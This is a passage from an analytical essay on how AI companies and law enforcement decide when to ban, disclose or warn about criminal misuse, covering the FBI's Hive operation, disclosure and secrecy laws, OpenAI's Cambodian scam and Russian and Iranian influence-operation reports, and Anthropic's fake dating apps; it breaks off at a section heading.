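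The FBI also found that only about a fifth of Hive's victims had reported the attack to the police, so it would have missed most of them by waiting for calls. Cynthia Kaiser, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, said in CyberScoop's *The FBI's Cynthia Kaiser on how the bureau fights ransomware* (2023) that agents had approached some organisations that did not yet know they were targets. An AI company that reads a criminal's conversations can also learn of victims who have not reported an attack or do not know they are targets, although it has no local offices to send someone from.

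Staying hidden still meant that agents watched Hive continue its attacks, as Garland described. A decryption key also could not stop the gang from publishing data it had already stolen. Officials announced no arrests on the day of the takedown, and Tucker and Bajak reported in *We hacked the hackers* (2023) that the FBI had dismantled the network "at least temporarily". Crenshaw said the operation had destroyed Hive's reputation among criminals but had not stopped its members from committing crimes. That autumn, a new gang called Hunters International appeared with Hive's software, which it said it had bought.

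### Why the two decisions differed

Smith told The Record that before the FBI releases a key, it weighs whether doing so would expose the investigation and make it impossible to act against the criminals, and how it would affect getting justice for all the victims in the long run. With Hive, he said, the FBI could prevent so many payments that the benefit outweighed those concerns. It had also come to see cutting off a gang's income as a way of attacking the gang. Austin Berglas, formerly of the FBI, told SC Media that the bureau had learned "huge lessons" between the two cases.

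Secrecy was probably also easier to keep in the Hive case. Hive's affiliates attacked one organisation at a time, and each victim needed its own key. REvil's universal key would have freed up to 1,500 businesses at once, in a case that journalists around the world were following. It would also have passed through Kaseya and dozens of IT firms, and somebody would probably have disclosed it.

But the FBI told about 1,000 of Hive's earlier victims early in that operation, and none of them exposed it. In the Kaseya case in July 2021, the FBI could perhaps have started by telling the schools and towns, asked them to say that they had recovered from backups, and accepted some risk of a leak. The public testimony does not show whether anyone considered this.

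### The Justice Department's rule on comment

The policy that Wray cited in the Senate is the Justice Department's *Confidentiality and Media Contacts Policy*. Under it, the department generally does not confirm that an investigation exists or comment on its progress until prosecutors have publicly filed charges. The reasons include protecting evidence, the safety of witnesses and the reputations of people who may never face charges. The silence therefore has no fixed limit and can last for years if the case never reaches court.

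Justice Department staff may depart from the rule when the public needs reassurance that the right agency is investigating, or when releasing information is necessary to protect public safety. A US attorney (the chief federal prosecutor for a district) or an assistant attorney general must approve such statements in advance, except in an emergency. The department has also made exceptions for cases that had already received a lot of publicity, according to its page about its announcements.

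The rule allows officials to share what their duties require, so they can still warn victims privately. The Hive operation clearly complied, since agents spoke to more than a thousand victims and said nothing in public. The rule also allows a general public warning that does not describe the investigation. During the Kaseya case, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published advice on the attack without mentioning the decryption key.

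The policy covers only the department's own staff, contractors and partners, so it doesn't bind AI companies. A company that reports a user to the FBI can still publish what it found, even if the FBI won't confirm an investigation. The company would be wise to ask the FBI first, but it wouldn't have to comply if the FBI asked it not to publish. The part of the policy most worth copying is its exception, which allows disclosure for public safety and specifies who must approve it.

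### Delays to data-breach notices

Companies that lose people's personal data are usually required by law to tell them. Every American state has such a law, and most let the police postpone the notice. In California, for example, a company may wait if a law enforcement agency determines that telling people would impede a criminal investigation. It must notify them promptly once the agency decides that doing so would no longer impede the investigation. California's law does not limit how long the delay can last.

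The federal rules on health records are stricter about how officials request a delay. An official who asks in person or by phone can delay a notice for no more than 30 days, and the hospital or insurer must write down the request and the official's name. A longer delay requires a written statement from the official specifying its length.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has a much narrower exception. Since December 2023, a listed company that decides a hacking incident is material, meaning important to investors, has had to report it to them within four business days. The attorney general can postpone the report by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay is 30 days, according to the law firm Hunton. The attorney general can add another 30 and then,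 in extraordinary national-security cases, a final 60. After that, only the SEC can extend the delay.

Skadden (2023), another law firm, explains that a company that has requested a delay must still file on time if the attorney general has not answered. It advises companies to approach the FBI as early as possible, even before they have decided whether the incident is material. Under Justice Department guidelines, a delay depends on whether the disclosure would be dangerous, not whether the attack was. Valid reasons include a planned operation against the hackers, so a listed company in Kaseya's position could now get an official delay while the FBI prepared one.

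The SEC's delay covers only the report to investors, so a company may still warn its customers privately. That may not help when it has a great many customers. In April 2024 AT&T learned that hackers had taken the call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and AT&T announced the breach on 12 July. Warning that many people privately would have made the breach public, so customers found out twelve weeks after the company did.

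These laws apply to AI companies as they do to other businesses, though the SEC's rule covers only listed companies such as Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet. They cover leaks from an AI company's own systems. If a criminal uses a chatbot to break into a hospital, the hospital must notify patients. The AI company may know about the break-in first, but no breach law requires it to warn the hospital or forbids it from doing so. For misuse cases, the laws can therefore serve only as an example to follow, and the health rule is the most useful part because it requires the police to set an end date for a long delay.

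### Court orders not to tell the user

The rule most likely to silence an AI company is in the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law on the data that online services hold for their users. Prosecutors who demand a user's data with a warrant, subpoena or court order can also ask a judge to forbid the company from telling anyone about the demand. The judge must have reason to believe that disclosure would endanger someone's life or safety, or lead to flight from prosecution, destruction of evidence, intimidation of witnesses, or other serious damage to the investigation.

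The judge also decides how long the order lasts. The Act sets no maximum, and in the past some orders had no end date. Microsoft sued over this in 2016. In 2017 the Justice Department told prosecutors to ask for no more than a year in most cases, and Microsoft dropped the lawsuit. When the FBI demands basic customer records in a national-security investigation, it can impose silence without first going to a judge, though the company can then ask a court to review the secrecy requirement.

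Such an order binds any AI company that receives one. The Act covers firms that store or process data for the public, which seems to include a company whose chatbot keeps people's conversations and files. The order only forbids the company to disclose the government's demand. A company that had already found a scam itself could still warn the victims, as long as the warning did not reveal that prosecutors had asked about the scammer. If any warning would reveal that, the company would have to ask the judge to change the order.

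An order to keep quiet about a demand does not normally require the company to keep the user's account open, but the suspect could infer from a sudden ban that there is an investigation. A sensible company would speak to the prosecutor before banning the user, unless the account was being used to hurt someone in the meantime. The Act separately allows companies to volunteer information to the police when they believe that somebody's life is in danger.

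### What banks may not tell their customers

Banks have the strictest rules against tipping off suspects. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act requires them to send the Treasury a suspicious-activity report when they suspect that a customer is laundering money or committing certain other crimes. Bank staff may not tell anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it, or reveal anything that would show that it has. Deliberately breaking this rule is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The rule applies without a request from a judge or police officer, and it never expires.

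But the secrecy does not cover the facts behind the report. A bank can warn a customer that the person asking for a transfer looks like a fraudster, as long as it doesn't mention a report. It can also close a suspicious account without giving the reason. In return, the Act protects banks from being sued for reporting their customers.

Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence for people in banking and other regulated businesses to disclose that someone has reported suspected money laundering, if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The ban lasts as long as a disclosure could prejudice an investigation, and the person who holds the information has to judge when that risk has passed. British banks may warn fraud victims but must take care that the warning does not reach the suspect.

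In Britain, a bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to make it. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal blocks the payment for another 31 days, which a court can extend to about six months. Meanwhile the bank cannot safely explain the delay, even to a customer who has done nothing wrong.

Neither law's reporting rules apply to an AI company unless it also runs a financial business, but one British offence applies more widely. Anyone who knows or suspects that officers are conducting a money-laundering investigation, and makes a disclosure likely to prejudice it, can go to prison for up to five years. An AI company could be at risk if it learned of such an investigation from British police and then told the suspect why it had closed their account.

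The banks' rules are an imperfect guide for AI companies because they depend on a confidential place to send reports and legal protection for those who send them. AI companies have no equivalent for most kinds of misuse. A permanent ban on disclosure would also make threat reports difficult to publish.

AI companies could easily adopt one practice from American banks. Police sometimes want a criminal's account left open so that they can follow the money. In 2007 the Treasury's financial-crimes office advised banks to get such requests in writing, from a supervisor, with an end date no more than six months away. The bank still decides whether to close the account. AI companies have no such guidance. If an officer asks one to leave a scammer's account running, no rule requires anyone to put the request in writing or set an end date.

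## A scam network in Cambodia, 2026

Poipet, a city on Cambodia's border with Thailand, has a reputation for compounds where criminal gangs run online scams. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI banned a network of ChatGPT accounts that was probably working in or around the city. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, and it passed further signals to other companies and to authorities. It described the case publicly on 31 July in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) and did not mention any police request to leave the accounts open.

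### What OpenAI published and what it left out

The network ran several kinds of scam at once. Some members used dating profiles to win people's trust and then suggested investing in cryptocurrency or gold. Others offered fake bonuses from gambling sites, or posed as police and demanded a fine for some serious crime. The network used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, and to make pictures of passports, legal notices and trading screens.

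OpenAI divides scams like these into a "ping" (the first contact), a "zing" (stirring up a strong emotion) and a "sting" (taking the money). In this case the zing included promises of risk-free returns and instructions to keep the conversation secret. The sting was usually an activation fee, an invented fine or a deposit to unlock a reward, and the scammers then asked for a screenshot of the transfer.

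That description would fit thousands of other scams, so the gang learned almost nothing new from it. Scammers seem to pay attention to what people write about them. Some in Cambodia told ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its messages, possibly because people had started to treat them as a sign of AI writing. But a general description is less useful to victims. Someone already talking to one of these scammers might have recognised the pattern, but OpenAI's text didn't include the name of any fake firm, website or persona that they could have checked.

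OpenAI had been more specific a year earlier. Its *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) named two supposed employers, Hyesung Advertising and Lightning Shared Scooter Co, whose messages came from ChatGPT users who were probably in Cambodia. A jobseeker who searched for either name could have found the warning. OpenAI said it had not verified what the two companies were, so it was evidently willing to name a scam's brand without knowing who was behind it.

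In the Poipet case, OpenAI also left out how many accounts it banned, when it banned them, when WhatsApp's lead arrived and who received the signals it shared, all of which it must have known. Other gaps reflect the limits of what it could see. Based on the scammers' messages, it thought they might have dealt with hundreds of targets. It did not know the total losses and could not confirm the scammers' claims that some people had lost thousands of dollars. It did not say who the victims were or where they lived.

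OpenAI has little reason to keep the date of the ban secret, since the scammers know when they lost their accounts. The date of WhatsApp's lead is more sensitive because it might help them work out what gave them away, but naming the month would have done little harm by the end of July. Without these dates, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI took two days or two months to act. A commenter on Schneier's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) asked how long the network had been using ChatGPT before the ban, and why OpenAI had needed WhatsApp to alert it.

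At least part of the answer to the second question is that scammers mostly ask ChatGPT for translations and short messages. A flirtatious message looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that a stranger is sending it to dozens of people, and WhatsApp can notice that more easily.

### Who could have warned the victims

OpenAI probably could not have contacted most of the victims itself, since it saw only what the scammers pasted into ChatGPT. But that material may have been enough for someone else to find the victims. A screenshot of a bank transfer, for example, often shows the payer's name and bank.

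OpenAI had better information in a case it called "Date Bait", from its February 2026 report. A network that was very likely in Cambodia advertised a fake dating agency, Klub Romantis, to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where a "mentor" pressed them to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "missions". Finally the scammers tried to extract one large payment, which they called the "kill". One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah (about $1,200, although OpenAI's caption gives $12,000) to correct an invented data error.

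The network's daily status reports identified each victim and gave the size of the planned "kill", so they could serve as a list of people to warn. If the reports identified victims only by their Telegram names, OpenAI could have given those names to Telegram. It could also have given any payment details to the victims' banks and digital wallet providers. OpenAI estimated that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, so even a week's delay would have mattered.

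The other Cambodian case in that report, "False Witness", was a network that posed as law firms and the FBI to rob people who had already lost money to fraud. It invented at least six firms, charged a 15 per cent "service fee" before it would release the supposedly recovered money, and gave victims bogus confidentiality agreements to discourage them from asking anyone else for help. The FBI published an alert in August 2025, and at least one of the real law firms that the scammers were impersonating also warned the public. OpenAI published its account six months after the FBI's alert, but the gap mattered less than it did for "Date Bait" because the FBI had already told people what to look for.

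WhatsApp could have reached the Poipet victims most directly. It can't read encrypted messages, but it knows which phone numbers a scammer's account has contacted. OpenAI could read the scammers' drafts but mostly did not know who received them. Together, the two companies could have identified the people most at risk and shown them a warning in the chat.

The best time for such a warning is when the scammer's account disappears. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), WhatsApp banned fake investment groups run by another network, probably also in Cambodia. The scammers then told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups. OpenAI knew this because one of its investigators had received the messages. A short notice from WhatsApp explaining the ban would have made that excuse much harder to believe.

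Banks can delay a payment and ask the customer about it, and American banks may warn a customer about a fraudster as long as they don't reveal that they have reported anyone. But many victims pay in cryptocurrency. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, more than to any other kind of scam. Most of these victims have to buy the cryptocurrency with ordinary money first, which gives their bank one chance to intervene.

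The police can get court orders to freeze money, ask foreign police forces to raid a compound, and phone victims with some hope that they will listen. But they can't do much about scams they never hear of, and *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that people very rarely made formal reports. Companies could tell the police about some of the scams that go unreported.

Even a phone call from the police may look like part of the scam. The FBI's *Increase in Companies Falsely Claiming an Ability to Recover Funds* tells anyone contacted by someone claiming to be from the FBI to check with their local field office. AI companies could likewise tell people how to confirm a warning using contact details they look up themselves.

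OpenAI does have one direct way to reach potential victims, through ChatGPT. OpenAI estimates that people use it to check for scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers use it. If OpenAI gave the model the names of fake firms from its investigations, ChatGPT could warn people who were already suspicious. Scammers could also ask about their own brands, but they would already have lost their accounts by then.

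### Scammers who may be captives

The people sending these messages may not be free to stop. The FBI says that organised criminals in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. The Poipet accounts contained signs of forced labour. Users kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations appeared to refer to people being detained and trying to escape. OpenAI could not tell which users were there against their will.

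A sudden ban could make things worse for such a worker, who may earn less for the gang without the tool that translates their messages. A gang that keeps a ledger of fines may well punish them for it. The ban also cuts off a source of information, since OpenAI learned about the escape attempts only because the accounts were active. These problems would not justify leaving a scam running, but they are a good reason to send any evidence of captivity to anti-trafficking police before closing the accounts.

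Referring the case to the police could also harm captives, because officers may arrest them in a raid. Some of the Poipet conversations were about whether people forced by a gang to run scams could be prosecuted. A company that makes a referral should therefore tell the police that some users may be trafficking victims, and include the records of debts and fines, which could help those victims defend themselves against charges.

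Publishing too much could also expose individual workers. If OpenAI had quoted a message about an escape plan, the gang's managers might have worked out who wrote it. OpenAI mentioned the escape attempts only in general terms and blacked out parts of the job adverts it reproduced, which seems right.

OpenAI could have said more to the people the gang was trying to recruit. The adverts offered "chatter" jobs in Poipet with flights, meals, accommodation and visas. The Record reported that they targeted people in India, which OpenAI's text doesn't mention. That was probably the most useful fact in the case for someone in India considering such a job. Publishing it would have done the investigation little harm, because the accounts were already gone.

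Another reader of Schneier's blog hoped that gangs would replace their captive workers with AI. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a case in which AI did most of the talking, but the scammers' human helpers seem to have been paid freelancers rather than captives.

### Anthropic's fake dating apps

Anthropic reported that a studio in China built more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans and used Claude to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the apps as fully human. Users bought coins to keep sending messages. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media to make the apps seem genuine. With so little human labour, the studio reached far more people in two weeks than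 the hundreds OpenAI saw in the Poipet case.

Anthropic published ten of the apps' names, along with some of the studio's web domains and other technical traces. It privately told Apple and Google which publisher accounts the studio had used in their app stores and how the apps hid their real features from reviewers. It also shared relevant findings with the other AI labs whose models the studio had used. Anthropic described the main tricks for hiding features in its public report too, which could help both other app stores and copycats. Publishing the names was more clearly useful, since they could help users recognise the apps.

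But Anthropic published the names about five months after the two weeks it described, and did not mention any notice to the 25,000 people. They would have been much easier to reach than the Poipet victims because Apple and Google can see who has installed an app. The two companies could have messaged those users and refunded purchases made through their stores, though not payments that the apps sent through outside processors. The studio's software also tracked which users suspected they were talking to a bot, and those users would presumably have been the most likely to believe a warning. Anthropic did not say whether the stores had removed the apps.

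Some users had told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. It would be painful for them to learn from a list of domain names that they had been confiding in a machine.

### Do warnings reduce losses?

*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* finds little evidence on whether they do. Some kinds of teaching do seem to help. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised experiment in which short online lessons made American adults less susceptible to fraud. With a reminder, the effect lasted at least three months, and the lessons did not make people less willing to invest in general.

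In a trial in Uganda that measured actual losses, Matthew Bird and Rafael Mazer gave mobile-money customers an audio game in which they practised responding to scams by pressing keys on their phones. *What Uganda's IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention*, published by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, gives the results for 27,162 users. Six to nine months later, the trained group had lost 20 per cent less money to fraud, and the share who reported a loss had fallen from 7.1 to 5.7 per cent. Text messages giving the same advice had no meaningful effect on people who had not played the game.

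This is discouraging for threat reports, which give general advice and mainly reach journalists, researchers and other companies. Few people in the middle of a romance scam are likely to read one.

Warnings addressed to specific victims have worked better. *Calling all fraud fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run with the US Postal Inspection Service, of 2,253 people who had already fallen for scams sent by post. Over four months, those who received the mailings were five percentage points less likely to respond to another scam than those who received nothing. This is a modest gain, but letters are cheap to send. In a related trial, *A fraud awareness mail campaign*, a letter told each person that they had paid a scammer and might be a target again.

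The FBI phones victims while they are still being scammed. In a programme called Operation Level Up, agents look for victims using social media and public records of cryptocurrency transactions, according to TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes*. KTVU's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* reported that the FBI notified 3,780 people in 2025, 78 per cent of whom did not know they were being scammed. The FBI estimated that this saved them more than $225 million, or about $60,000 each.

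That estimate is much weaker evidence than the postal trial, because it depends on a guess about how much more people would have paid, and some would have realised the truth by themselves. But the calls very likely helped, since most of the people had no idea that they were being robbed. The FBI also referred 38 of the victims to a specialist for suicide intervention. An AI company thinking of sending its own warnings would need to consider what might happen to people after they read them.

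### How quickly banned networks return

OpenAI said in October 2025 that scam centres very often try to restart after a disruption, changing some of their habits to avoid detection. By July 2026 it had published at least five reports involving scams from Cambodia, beginning with *Romance-baiting scam* (2025). The reports may describe different gangs, so they don't show how long any one gang stayed away.

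Gangs can also move their workers. During Cambodia's crackdown on scam centres, The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) reported that AI was helping the centres switch quickly to new targets and locations. American and Chinese police disrupted dozens of centres earlier in 2026, but The Record's story on Poipet reported that the centres were still spreading.

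The clearest figure for how quickly a banned operator can return comes from a different kind of misuse. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down the networks it used. The operator was back within days. The dating-app studio also bought its access through resellers who rotate accounts, so it could probably have returned just as fast. Some scammers in Poipet may have had to open new accounts by hand, which would probably have taken only a little longer.

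### Banning now or waiting

Suppose a network defrauds 20 people a day, or 600 over 30 days if nobody intervenes. An AI company has found some of the network's accounts. Banning them today would stop 40 per cent of the fraud for 5 days, until the network recovered. That would spare 20 × 0.4 × 5 = 40 people.

The company could instead watch for 7 days, find most of the network and then stop 90 per cent of the fraud for the remaining 23 days. That would spare 20 × 0.9 × 23 = 414 people, but 140 others would lose money during the wait. If private warnings reached half of those 140 and everyone warned listened, another 70 would be spared, bringing the total to 484. An immediate ban that was as thorough and lasting as the later one would spare 20 × 0.9 × 30 = 540.

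| What the company does | People spared | People defrauded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 600 |
| Bans the known accounts now | 40 | 560 |
| Waits 7 days, then bans | 414 | 186 |
| Waits 7 days, warns victims, then bans | 484 | 116 |
| Bans the whole network now | 540 | 60 |

These invented numbers strongly favor waiting, but only because of what the investigators learn. Once they know enough for a thorough ban, 18 more people are scammed each day they wait, or 8 if warnings reach half of the victims, so an investigation with no end date can easily cancel out the benefit of waiting.

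The comparison also understates the benefit of banning early, because a company can ban a network more than once. If it caught the network every time it recovered and stopped 40 per cent of the fraud throughout the month, it would spare 240 people. Waiting would then spare more people only if the later ban stopped more than about 52 per cent of the fraud for the full 23 days. Operators return quickly, so the ban may not last that long.

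Warnings might also give the investigation away. Hive's earlier victims kept quiet about their keys, but someone who thinks they are in love may well ask the scammer whether the warning is true. If the gang then disappeared, the company would have protected only the 40 people whom an early ban would have spared. The warnings would therefore be worth sending only if the chance of this was below about 16 per cent. The warnings may also persuade fewer people than the example assumes. If they worked only as well as the letters in the postal trial, 70 warnings would spare three or four people instead of 70.

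A company can estimate some of these numbers. It knows how many accounts it has found, and it can record how long accounts with the same habits take to reappear after a ban. It will miss some of the returning accounts, so its bans will seem to last longer than they do. It can also estimate how much of a network it has found by comparing its findings with another company's. If WhatsApp independently identified 100 of a gang's workers and OpenAI had already found 60 of them, then OpenAI had probably found about 60 per cent of the gang.

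The number of people defrauded each day is harder to estimate because the scammers' own figures are unreliable. Banks and messaging services could supply better ones. The hardest figure to estimate is the share of fraud that a ban on ChatGPT accounts prevents. A gang that uses ChatGPT mainly for translation can switch to another tool the same afternoon, so the true figure may be much closer to zero than to 40 per cent. A joint ban by WhatsApp and OpenAI would probably prevent more, since the gang would lose contact with its victims as well as its translation tool.

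In this example the result depends more on how long a ban lasts than on how thorough it is. OpenAI has not said how long the Poipet network stayed away.

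## A Russian front organisation in Latin America, 2026

On 8 October 2026, ten weeks after its report on the scam network in Poipet, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that were running influence operations, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operation, which OpenAI called "Dark Clark", controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America. The Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines", placed articles under the names of seven invented journalists. The people these operations deceived included teachers, editors and researchers. Most had lost no money and probably suspected nothing, so they would find out only if somebody told them.

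### What the Russians did

The Russian accounts mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and sometimes targeted domestic politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's findings, the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to make some forgeries, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reported that some of the fakes spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

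In one internal report, the operators said that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Peru from a fake address in the name of Lima's regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement before and during the Second World War. Some Ukrainians admire him for seeking independence, but his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators said some schools complied and sent back photographs (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*).

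The story then spread to Poland, where it was bound to cause anger. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found a Peruvian news report of one such school event and a Polish article about it. The Polish article led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest that Poland deny entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

The Social Research Center, a quieter project, described itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. The operators used a persona called Mia Clark to hire local researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research. Articles about Indian migrants do not hurt Ukraine, so the operators may have been building credibility and contacts to exploit later.

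### Seven invented journalists

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write emails offering them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the seven names, published from July 2025 to October 2026 in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

The same accounts generated social media comments in English and Persian, which hardly anyone liked or answered. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a commercial firm working for a client, but could not identify the firm.

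Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had given the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled to produce such language a few years ago. The Russians benefited less from AI, and Linvill thought that using ChatGPT as a shortcut had helped to get them caught.

### The Breakout Scale

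OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Nimmo later joined OpenAI's investigations team. The scale has six categories, and an operation moves up as its material reaches new kinds of audience.

| Category | How far the material has spread | OpenAI's ratings in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | |
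| 2 | Several platforms, or several communities on one platform | The Iranian comments |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into the mainstream press | The Iranian articles |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | |

Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted. In May 2024, The Record reported that none of the operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject had scored above Category 2. OpenAI has now exposed 30 operations and says those that get material into real news outlets tend to reach more people than those that rely on fake social media accounts.

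The rating sounds more alarming than the facts behind it. It depends mainly on one politician's reaction to one story, and if he had ignored it, Dark Clark would probably have been a 4. The scale measures who passed the material on, because outsiders can check that. It does not show whether anybody changed their mind, and a Polish nationalist who already despised Bandera's admirers needed little persuading.

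Publishing the rating also helps the operators, whose job included convincing their superiors that they were effective. An American company has now called their work the widest-reaching it has ever caught. OpenAI did at least counter this by adding that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". A manager in Russia who reads that has good reason to doubt all their reports. That may hurt the operation more than losing its ChatGPT accounts, which it used mostly for paperwork.

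### Who was behind Dark Clark

OpenAI said that the operators appeared to be in Russia but did not attribute the campaign to a particular organisation. It pointed to possible links with Politology, also called La Compania, which grew out of the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of Wagner. In February 2026 the journalism group Forbidden Stories and its partners reported, based on leaked documents, that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had taken over Politology.

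The evidence linking the operators to Politology is thin. They claimed credit for things that others had already traced to Politology, such as an invented story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. But they habitually claimed credit for other people's work, so these claims may also have been false. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. Politology's staff might do that to see what was publicly known about them, but rivals or admirers might ask too. OpenAI was right to leave open whether the operators were linked to Politology.

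Some later coverage left out this caution. A month later, the Ukrainian site BlackSeaNews reported that Politology had run the campaign, citing OpenAI's researchers. Alexander Dubrovsky, writing for Radio Free Europe's Russian service, blamed the Russian special services in the summary at the top of his article. Both may turn out to be right. But a company that mentions a suspect should expect some readers to treat the suspicion as fact, which is one more reason to explain how weak the evidence is.

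### What OpenAI could have known in June

In mid-April 2026, before the Peruvian forgery, schools in Ecuador received emails that appeared to come from the education ministry's training office. *Ministra de Educación presenta denuncia en la Fiscalía por manipulación política* (Moreira, 2026) reported that the emails announced a compulsory programme called "Loyalty and Service: New Guardians of the Homeland". The programme included an oath, and schools had to send photographs as proof to the same fake address. A video then circulated of children taking an oath in front of an Ecuadorian flag and a photograph of President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the founder of the private military company Blackwater.

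On 16 June Ecuador's education minister, Gilda Alcívar, denounced the emails as orchestrated political manipulation. El Telégrafo's *Alcívar denuncia una presunta campaña de manipulación política en escuelas* (2026) reported that the emails were sent from a Gmail account to head teachers in Quito and Guayaquil, and that the ministry had filed a criminal complaint. BlackSeaNews described Dark Clark as targeting schools in both Ecuador and Peru. The Ecuadorian scheme closely resembles the Peruvian one, including in its photographs, so the same operators very probably ran both. OpenAI published its account 16 weeks after the minister spoke.

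NPR, Antoniuk and Bot Mutiny give no date for the discovery of the accounts or for the bans, so it is unclear whether OpenAI already knew in June. The operators had told their superiors about getting stories into the Polish press. If the Polish article of 2 July was one of those stories, at least one of their accounts was still open more than two weeks after Alcívar's statement. OpenAI may have been watching that account by then or may not have found it yet.

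If OpenAI had not found the operation by June, it had no decision to make then, but it did have a lead. A government had just published the distinctive name of a forged programme, and an AI company can search its records for such a phrase. Even if ChatGPT did not write the emails, the operators' progress reports would probably have mentioned the programme. Investigators could catch operations like this one sooner by following the news in the countries that Russia targets. It is easier to follow the news from Washington than from Quito, and social media companies have similarly been criticised for neglecting some regions.

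If OpenAI did know, it had a strong reason to tell the Ecuadorian ministry or the prosecutors privately. A private message would have told the operators nothing new, since the minister had already said on video that the forgery had failed. The minister might have announced a Russian plot the next day, leading the operators to abandon their accounts. But Ecuadorians would probably blame an oath of loyalty to the president on his government or his opponents, and prosecutors might have spent months investigating the wrong people.

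An earlier warning might also have undermined the Polish story. If Peru's education authorities had known in June that someone was forging such instructions, they could have said so before the Polish press took up the subject in July. The warning would still have come too late for the Peruvian schools, which held their events around May.

OpenAI had one good reason to be slow. It was reading the boasts of people who lied to their bosses. If it had told a foreign government that Russians had tricked the country's schools, and then learned that the operators had made this up, the mistake would have been embarrassing and possibly harmful. But asking the ministry is the quickest way to check. Ecuador's ministry had the emails and the sending address, and could have confirmed the match in an afternoon. OpenAI says it shared information on both operations with the relevant authorities. The accounts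 of its report by Bot Mutiny, NPR and Antoniuk do not specify which authorities or when.

### Naming the centre and its staff

OpenAI named the Social Research Center but concluded that its employees had "conducted research tasks in good faith". They now have a Russian front on their CVs, which may make it harder for some of them to find work, and the experts they interviewed may refuse to speak to them again. The employees have presumably lost their salaries too.

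But leaving out the centre's name would have served its real researchers badly. They wrote much of its output, so the centre did not need ChatGPT to function, and Mia Clark could have kept emailing them instructions and paying them after the bans. Publishing the name was the surest way to let them know who they worked for, so they could leave before the operators asked for something worse than a study of Indian migrants. It also warned the people they might have interviewed next.

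The most important thing OpenAI could publish about the employees was that they had acted in good faith, and it said so plainly. OpenAI could have been wrong about some of them, because it could see how the operators wrote about their staff but not what each employee privately suspected. Still, publishing an unfounded suspicion would do more damage than wrongly clearing one person, and OpenAI could correct a wrong clearance later.

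OpenAI gave no such assurance in August about the Israeli representatives of the International Burke Institute, the sham think tank. The difference is reasonable if OpenAI had evidence of innocence only in the other case. But readers who compare the two reports may take the silence as a hint of guilt, so it would help to say that the evidence does not settle whether the representatives were innocent.

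The Burke Institute also used the names of people who had no involvement with it. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found at least three of its current and former experts on the institute's list of affiliates. None had heard of the institute, which suggests nobody had warned them before OpenAI published.

OpenAI could have contacted the Latin American researchers a day or two before publishing its report. Some would have written straight to Mia Clark to ask if it was true, as a victim of a romance scam might. Before the bans, that could have wrecked the investigation, but afterwards the operators already knew that OpenAI had caught them, so the worst outcome was the report leaking slightly early. NPR and Antoniuk do not quote any of the researchers, so it is hard to say how they learned the news or how it affected them.

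### What the editors were told

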